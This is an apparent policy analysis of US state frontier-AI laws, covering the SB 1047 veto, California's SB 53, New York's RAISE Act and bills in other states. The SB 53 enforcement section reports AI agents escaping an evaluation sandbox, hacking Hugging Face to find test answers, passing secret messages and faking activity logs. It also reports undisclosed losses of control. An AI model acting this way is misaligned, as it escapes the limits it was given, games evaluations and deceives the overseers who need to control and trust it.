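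The argument that lobbying led to the veto rests mainly on who had access to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. The investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, though that covered dozens of other policies too. Newsom told the paper that on bills like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

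That remark suggests that lobbying could have tipped the decision, but not that it did. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred Hollywood figures were pressing Newsom to sign the bill. Newsom had recently approved limits on "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of a trade group whose members included Meta, Google and Amazon. But critics of his closeness to the industry could point to his two vetoes of bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks.

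Newsom's actions before and after the veto give some support to the view that he sincerely disagreed with the bill. The AI bills he signed that September mostly regulate uses of the technology, as his veto message recommended, and he had publicly raised his concern about innovation before the veto. It is less clear whether that concern was justified. Zvi noted that the share prices of Nvidia and other large AI companies barely moved on 17 September or on the first trading day after the veto, although this is little evidence of how the bill would have affected start-ups. Newsom may also have heard some false claims about the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, said that opponents had misdescribed which developers the bill covered and what its shutdown requirement involved.

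The best evidence about the governor's objections came a year later, when he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, that law covers only models above a computing threshold, regardless of how people use them, so two of his main complaints about SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53. Yet he said that SB 53 "strikes that balance" between protecting the public and letting the industry thrive (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). SB 53 drew on a report he had commissioned, which fits his complaint about evidence. It also required much less of developers, which was probably the change that mattered most to him. The lighter duties would have appealed to him whether he was acting on strong convictions about innovation or trying to keep the industry's support.

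## How SB 53 passed a year after the veto

On the day of the veto, Newsom recruited experts to supply the evidence he had found lacking in SB 1047. Three academics led the group: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. California Governor's Office (2025) described the group's work as a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which is nearly the same wording as in the veto message.

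### From the expert report to the signature

The group released a draft in March 2025 and a 53-page final version on 17 June, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended more public disclosure by developers, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting incidents. It summed up this approach as "trust but verify". Companies would keep designing their own safety practices, but they would have to disclose them, and outsiders would have ways to check.

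Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and the public computing cluster CalCompute. The Senate passed it on 28 May, before the experts had finished their work. On 9 July he announced amendments that turned it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the experts' recommendations. Most of what became law was therefore added in the Assembly, and the Senate voted on those additions only once, at the end.

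After more amendments on 5 September, the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate agreed the next day by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Both totals were above two-thirds, a threshold SB 1047 had missed in the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

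This time Wiener could work from a report that Newsom had commissioned, and Newsom would have had trouble vetoing a bill based on his own experts' advice. In terms of the veto-bargaining model, the legislature had learned more about the governor's position and sent him a weaker bill. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

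### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, having stopped short of endorsing SB 1047. It still preferred federal rules but argued that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Meta called the bill a step towards balanced regulation.

OpenAI again warned against a patchwork of state laws. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to avoid duplicating the rules of similar democracies, noting that it had just agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Accepting the European code in place of SB 53 would have loosened California's rules, because SB 53 requires companies to publish certain safety documents in all cases, while the code requires publication only where "necessary".

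Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill but did not stop it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments reduced the number of workers the law protects.

### What the law requires

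SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual gross revenue above $500 million are classed as large frontier developers. The others have lighter duties, mainly a basic report on each model.

**Safety frameworks.** A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines with nearly the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased model weights and whether it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

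SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any role third parties played in them.

A company may run its most capable model internally for months before the public sees it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

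**Incident reports.** The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

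SB 53 requires developers to report imminent danger to an appropriate authority within 24 hours and to send all other reports to the emergency services office within 15 days. The office may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if that rule is at least roughly as strict, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack.

SB 53 bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025).

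Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The fines apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make false statements about catastrophic risk, fail to file an incident report or violate their own framework.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
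| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million | Changed |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish a redacted protocol | Write, follow and publish a framework, with redactions allowed | Kept |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | None | Dropped |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit | Dropped |
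| Safety testing | Required before release | Company describes its own approach | Weakened |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | None | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required at release | Added |
| Risks from internal use | No regular summaries | Regular summaries to the state | Added |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | Usually 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents | Weakened |
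| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Narrowed |
| Cloud providers | Must check some customers' identities | None | Dropped |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, without harm | Changed |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Kept |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one important way, because it lets the attorney general seek a fine against a company that ignores its own framework even if nothing has gone wrong. But the fines are small, at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

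### The first year of enforcement

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework the month before, and several competitors already had voluntary frameworks. The first public dispute came in February, over an OpenAI coding model that the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. Critics accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards its framework called for at that level, and OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought the company was avoiding admitting that it had not followed its plan, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 lets developers choose the wording of their frameworks, and vague wording helps them in such disputes.

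A much more serious test followed in July. While OpenAI was evaluating how well two models could hack, with their safety restrictions reduced, the models escaped their isolated environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the evaluation's answers. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

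At that hearing, Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. No one had died or been hurt, so most of the law's definition of a reportable incident did not apply.

The deception category is less clear. Later in August, after Snow had given his assessment, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to produce it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The state could argue that the deception was reportable if it also materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

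Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't easily check the number of incident reports either, because the emergency services office does not have to publish annual summaries until 2027.

Attorney General Rob Bonta had told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In September he announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity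 failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the same report.

Some of these accusations resemble violations of SB 53, but the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two older statutes in its caption, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim carries penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, though a court can count many violations. Bonta also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices (Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Several advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same unfair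 competition law that month (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

### Whether the veto blocked restraint or delayed it

SB 1047's requirements for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection became law a year after the veto, the last two in weaker forms. By late November 2026, California still had not enacted the bill's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, its duty of care, or its audit and shutdown requirements. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

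The argument that California lost the substance of SB 1047 rests on SB 53's lack of a safety standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025 that SB 53 set no standards for its disclosures, whereas SB 1047's duty of care would have let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before anyone was hurt.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. He is probably right about reporting. The bill defined incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the state. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the hack. Its ban on dangerous models exempted developers using a model only for training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. An outside auditor might have noticed weaknesses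 in the testing environment, but the first annual audit could have come after July.

The case for starting with transparency is that legislators in 2024 knew too little to write good safety standards. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that regulating early may entrench the wrong practices, while waiting may leave people unprotected. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and Cuéllar helped design the approach they are defending through their work on the 2025 report, but the paper acknowledges that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

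Frameworks can also affect what companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security, Fortune (2026) reported. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, though the company might have paused anyway.

This is a good argument against fixing a detailed safety standard in 2024, but a poor one against audits, which would have produced the kind of evidence SB 53's supporters wanted. Most of the early public information about the Hugging Face hack came from OpenAI and from researchers who needed its permission. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked.

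Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead. OpenAI, however, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Newsom's position has shifted too. By mid-September he had signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. But on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to handle mandatory outside verification, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). His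 veto of SB 1047 had blocked versions of all three. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so any requirements that need legislation will go to his successor. A bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber agree to treat it as urgent.

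## How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

A governor of New York can bargain over a bill after both houses have passed it, whereas Newsom had to sign or veto SB 1047 as the legislature sent it to him. In December 2025, Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after legislators agreed to repeal its text and replace it with language close to SB 53's.

### What both houses passed

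Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. On 12 June 2025 the Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22.

The bill covered any company, regardless of revenue, that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. According to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The term also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the sponsors wanted this rule to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

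The strongest provision banned deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime for a human. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for development and testing.

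Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* lists the other main duties. A developer had to put in place safeguards against unreasonable risk, publish a safety protocol and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These could include cases where nobody was hurt, such as a model acting on its own in a way that clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm.

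The sponsors had narrowed the bill before the vote. A draft of 3 June required a yearly outside audit, but the version that passed nine days later did not. Some summaries, including Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), wrongly attribute the removal of the audit requirement to Hochul.

### How a bill reaches the governor

New York's constitution requires the legislature to present bills to the governor, but in practice the governor asks for them in batches, according to *The Bill Passed* by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany. Senate rules allow 45 days to send a bill, but the sponsor can ask to hold it, and usually does until the governor is ready. Legislative leaders could force the governor to act sooner but have typically agreed to wait (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends*, 2025). Governors tend to leave the most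 contentious bills until December. The Senate delivered the RAISE Act on 9 December, almost six months after passing it (PolicyRisk, *S 6953*, 2025).

The governor then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If she does neither, it becomes law. But after the legislature's final adjournment she has 30 days, and a bill she doesn't sign dies, which is called a pocket veto. The legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s, but state officials treat bills delivered from 22 December onwards as open to a pocket veto. Reinvent Albany doubts that this practice is constitutional. The RAISE Act reached Hochul before that date, so she had to act by 20 December or let it become law unchanged.

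New York's constitution lets the legislature override a veto if two-thirds of the members elected to each house vote for the bill again (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, 2014). That takes 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members.

A chapter amendment lets the governor get a bill changed without vetoing it. She privately agrees with the leaders of both houses, and usually the sponsors, on a second bill that will amend the first. She signs the first bill, and the legislature normally passes the second between January and March. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) gives the example of a bill that cuts the limit on campaign donations from $18,000 to $2,000. A governor who dislikes the bill but fears bad press from a veto could sign it in return for a later bill setting the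 limit at $12,000.

The original text is law until the governor signs the amendment. The agreement to amend it isn't legally binding, but Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that either side had blocked.

### The December negotiation

Trade groups had been asking for a veto since June. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, told Hochul that the bill would add to a "harmful patchwork" of state rules (Hedger, 2025, *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*). The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, according to Lapowsky. More than 150 parents signed a letter to Hochul supporting the bill on 12 December, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which helped to arrange it.

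Hochul's first offer replaced the whole bill with language from SB 53, with few changes. It removed the ban on unsafe releases and the rule on distilled models, capped fines at $1 million and gave companies 15 days to report incidents. According to Lapowsky's sources, the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked, and the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

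Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* had reported that insiders thought a veto unlikely, but Hochul's rewrite changed those expectations. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) cited three people with knowledge of the talks, who said she had presented the rewrite as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They said a veto looked likely unless she compromised, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law.

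Hochul gave some ground in a deal with legislators, and she signed the original bill on 19 December. Legislators had won back the 72-hour deadline, and companies would have to report when they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes smaller wording changes that required companies to explain "in detail" how they handle risks, where Hochul's draft had asked how they "approach" them.

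One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a super PAC's attack on Bores, who was running for Congress, had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that donations have no effect on her decisions. Bores had also recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser, so donations alone don't reliably predict what she would do.

### The passed bill and the amended law

Gounardes himself introduced the chapter amendment in the Senate in January 2026. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026)). The table compares the bill both houses passed in June 2025 with the current law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

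| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
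| Safeguards | Must prevent unreasonable risk | Company must follow its own published framework |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, or certain events showing a greater risk of it | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Risks from internal use | No regular reports | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
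| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Takes effect | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The new office has more power than its Californian counterpart. It can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the statement must name its main owners if it is privately held. This requirement resembles a licence, but the law sets no safety test for registration.

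Counsel Stack dates the original text's entry into force to 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that postponed the law to 2027. Because of the delay between her two signatures, New York seems, on paper, to have banned unreasonably dangerous releases for about a week.

### Why the veto threat worked

A governor can get a new law on her own terms by threatening a veto. In the earlier example, the status quo was 0, the legislature wanted 8 and the governor wanted 3. When legislators made the only offer, they could send a bill at 6 and get it signed. A chapter amendment lets the governor make the last offer instead. She can propose her ideal of 3 rather than sign the bill at 6, and legislators should accept because a veto would leave them with 0.

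Legislators had good grounds for refusing Hochul's first offer, although this reasoning implies they should have taken it. The biggest companies already had to obey SB 53 in California, so a New York copy would mainly have let the state's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between that and a veto. If companies' practices were already at 3, an offer of 3 would have gained the legislature almost nothing. Hochul had reason to avoid a veto, because she was facing re-election and presenting New York as a leader on AI safety while Washington failed to act. A modest concession on deadlines and fines was less damaging to her than a public fight.

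In June, the bill passed both houses with well over the votes needed to override a veto. But Hochul never issued a veto for legislators to override, and the same members might not have voted against a governor who was deciding whether to sign their other bills. She signed 713 bills and vetoed 140 that year, according to City & State (2025). Some members may also have supported the bill in June because they expected her to soften it later, although the roll call can't show how many.

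Waiting until December to send Hochul the RAISE Act also weakened the legislature's position. If legislators had sent it in June, she could still have demanded changes, but she would have had no enacted California law to copy, because Newsom did not sign SB 53 until 29 September.

Legislators' best chance to keep the original bill came after Hochul had signed it. If either house had refused to pass the chapter amendment, the stronger text would have remained law. But breaking the agreement would have given Hochul a reason to veto future bills instead of negotiating, which would have hurt every member who wanted a bill signed.

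### Consistency with California

Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the deal as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Its president, Julie Samuels, had argued that matching laws in New York and California would amount to a national standard while Congress failed to act. Because the two laws share definitions, a company can write one safety framework and one report on each new model, and Cooley's lawyers think a single compliance programme can largely serve both states.

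This is a weak argument for dropping the ban on unsafe releases. A company that held back a dangerous model to comply with New York's law would not have broken California's. The final deal removed the main difference between the two states' laws in how safe a model had to be, but it kept the bill's shorter reporting deadline and added separate registration and new fees, all of which create extra paperwork.

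Hochul made a better objection in her approval message, which faulted the bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The Reason Foundation similarly complained in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill never defined an "unreasonable risk", which left state officials to decide what counted as one. Developers would have had trouble knowing in advance how much testing was enough. But courts often have to decide what is reasonable, and Hochul could have asked to clarify the standard instead of removing it.

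The sponsors still called the result a victory. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. New York did go beyond California on fines, deadlines and oversight, but the 72-hour deadline now applies to far fewer events than under the original bill. Like SB 53's definition, the amended law's definition of a reportable incident would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack only if the agents' deception of OpenAI met its conditions. The original definition could have covered the hack without any injury, if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The original bill would also have been in force by July 2026, but the amended law was not.

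New York lost more in safety duties than it gained in consistency. The amended law is still useful as a second means of enforcement, especially after doubts arose in California about whether companies were complying with SB 53.

### Preparing for 2027

The state spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to enforce the law. The new office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Developers that fail to file a disclosure statement face a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

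Berman and Oberfield had predicted early and frequent legal challenges. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) suggested that federal lawyers might argue that the law compels speech or burdens interstate commerce. In mid-November 2026, however, the law was still due to take effect on schedule.

Hochul has since shown interest in stricter rules. In September she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's AI oversight office might need a new law to require them, since the extra requirements mentioned in the current law concern reporting and publication.

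Gounardes has tried to restore some of what the RAISE Act lost. In May 2026 he introduced one bill to require outside verification of companies' compliance and another, S 10456, to make the new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. S 10456 is meant to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as still in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee.

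## Vetoes, veto threats and delays in other states

Outside California and New York, the hardest fights over state AI laws in 2024 and 2025 concerned businesses that use AI, not the companies that train frontier models. Legislators in Virginia, Connecticut, Texas and Colorado wanted to regulate "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They were mainly concerned about algorithmic discrimination, in which a system disadvantages people because of their race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. The bills placed duties on developers, who build these systems, and deployers, who use them. In 2026 Illinois enacted a frontier bill, and the White House fought another in Utah.

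### A veto in Virginia

Virginia's HB 2094 would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in decisions about jobs, education, health care, and financial and legal services. Deployers would have needed a plan for managing those risks, according to IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals. Democrats held narrow majorities in both chambers. The House passed the bill 51 to 47 and the Senate 21 to 19, and the House then accepted the Senate's changes 52 to 46 (VPAP's *HB2094* (2025)). Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. An override required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April.

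In *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), Youngkin argued that the bill would reduce jobs and investment in the state, and that existing laws on discrimination and privacy already protected consumers. He also thought it would burden small firms without legal departments the most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made similar points about small firms and existing law when it asked him on 19 February, the day the Senate passed the bill, to veto it.

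Youngkin's point about small firms has some force, since almost any business might buy hiring software. His point about existing law is weaker, because discrimination law mostly helps people after they have been treated unfairly, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked them. HB 2094 would have made companies look for problems earlier. Youngkin could also have sent the bill back with amendments under Virginia's constitution, but his message proposed none.

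Some advocates of regulation welcomed the veto. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the bill had too many loopholes to protect anyone. If laws are ranked only by strictness, as in the earlier examples, a group that wants strict rules should prefer a weak law to none. EPIC's position makes more sense if a weak law might satisfy legislators who would otherwise pass a better one, or become a model elsewhere. EPIC did warn other states not to repeat Virginia's mistakes.

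### Veto threats in Connecticut

Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut stopped a similar bill in two successive years without vetoing it. He and the bill's author, Senator James Maroney, were both Democrats. The 2024 version of SB 2 would have required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Microsoft and IBM supported it and Google was neutral, but the Consumer Technology Association, whose members are mostly smaller firms, opposed it (Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024)).

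The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 by 24 votes to 12 on 24 April 2024. The House speaker, Matt Ritter, could have spared Governor Lamont a veto threat by not scheduling a vote. Instead, he indicated that he might bring the bill to a vote unless the governor's staff explicitly threatened a veto. Lamont made the threat, and the bill died on 7 May, the day before the session ended, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*.

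Maroney tried again in 2025. Late amendments weakened the bill's requirements for companies to assess the likely effects of AI systems each year and to reduce algorithmic discrimination. The Senate passed it, but Lamont threatened another veto and Ritter again declined to call a vote. CT Mirror (2025) reported that Lamont's chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, thought a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first to regulate AI. Lamont did accept a privacy bill that year that let people opt out of some automated decisions in areas such as housing and employment.

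Because of the veto threat, House members never had to vote on SB 2, and the governor never had to write a veto message. A threat like this also leaves less evidence of how much support a bill had. The 24 senators who backed SB 2 in 2024 were exactly the two-thirds needed for an override in their chamber, but the record doesn't show whether the House would have come close.

In 2026 Maroney and Lamont made a deal that combined Maroney's AI proposals with the governor's own plans for chatbots, children's use of social media and a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets companies test products under lighter rules, in a single bill, SB 5. Lamont could not veto it without losing his own proposals. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to CT Mirror (2026), and Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Two years earlier he had objected partly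 because he preferred federal or multi-state action, but when he announced the signing, he said that Connecticut could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C." (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026).

SB 5 requires less of employers than SB 2 would have. Employers must tell applicants and staff when AI plays a substantial part in a decision about them, but they don't have to audit the software for bias or assess its risks, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains. Employers can't use the software as a defence against a discrimination claim, and courts may consider whether the employer tested it.

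The law also has a small section on frontier models. It protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to let staff report catastrophic risks anonymously, but it does not require safety frameworks or incident reports. Its definitions are nearly the same as those in California's SB 53. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, although the attorney general can also ask for a court order (Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026)). The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

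### A narrower bill in Texas

Texas legislators softened their bill before it reached the governor. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, had studied AI policy with Maroney in an informal group of state lawmakers. He wanted to write a "red state model" that other Republicans could copy. His first attempt, HB 1709, still required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, annual impact assessments and notices to consumers. Companies complained that the duties were too vague and broad, and Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025).

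HB 149 bans a few uses of AI instead of setting general duties for high-risk systems. It forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that unequal results alone do not prove intent. Suppose an employer's software rejects far more women than men, though nobody designed it to. HB 1709 would have required the employer to assess the software every year, but the employer has probably not violated HB 149.

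The Texas attorney general can demand information about an AI system after a single complaint, but must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected many businesses to be investigated but few to be punished. The fine is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

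Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed HB 149, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), on 22 June 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. In his signing message, published with the act's text, he told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing such laws. The US Senate removed the moratorium nine days later. Abbott's instruction suggests that Texas would have stopped enforcing HB 149 without waiting for a court ruling if the moratorium had passed.

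### Colorado's law after signature

Colorado's SB 24-205, like Connecticut's SB 2, covered AI used in important decisions rather than frontier models. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Senate passed it on 3 May 2024 and the House on 8 May, the last day of the session. Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the bill's original start date as 1 February 2026.

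Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May but published a letter listing his reservations. He thought it created a "complex compliance regime" for companies and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect (Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*). Trade groups had asked for a veto. Polis hoped the law would further a national conversation, and told businesses to use the long delay to help "fine tune the provisions" (Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024).

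Polis gave up a strong bargaining position when he signed the bill, because the law would then take effect unless majorities in both chambers agreed to change it. Hochul later avoided this problem in New York by getting legislators to agree to her changes before she signed.

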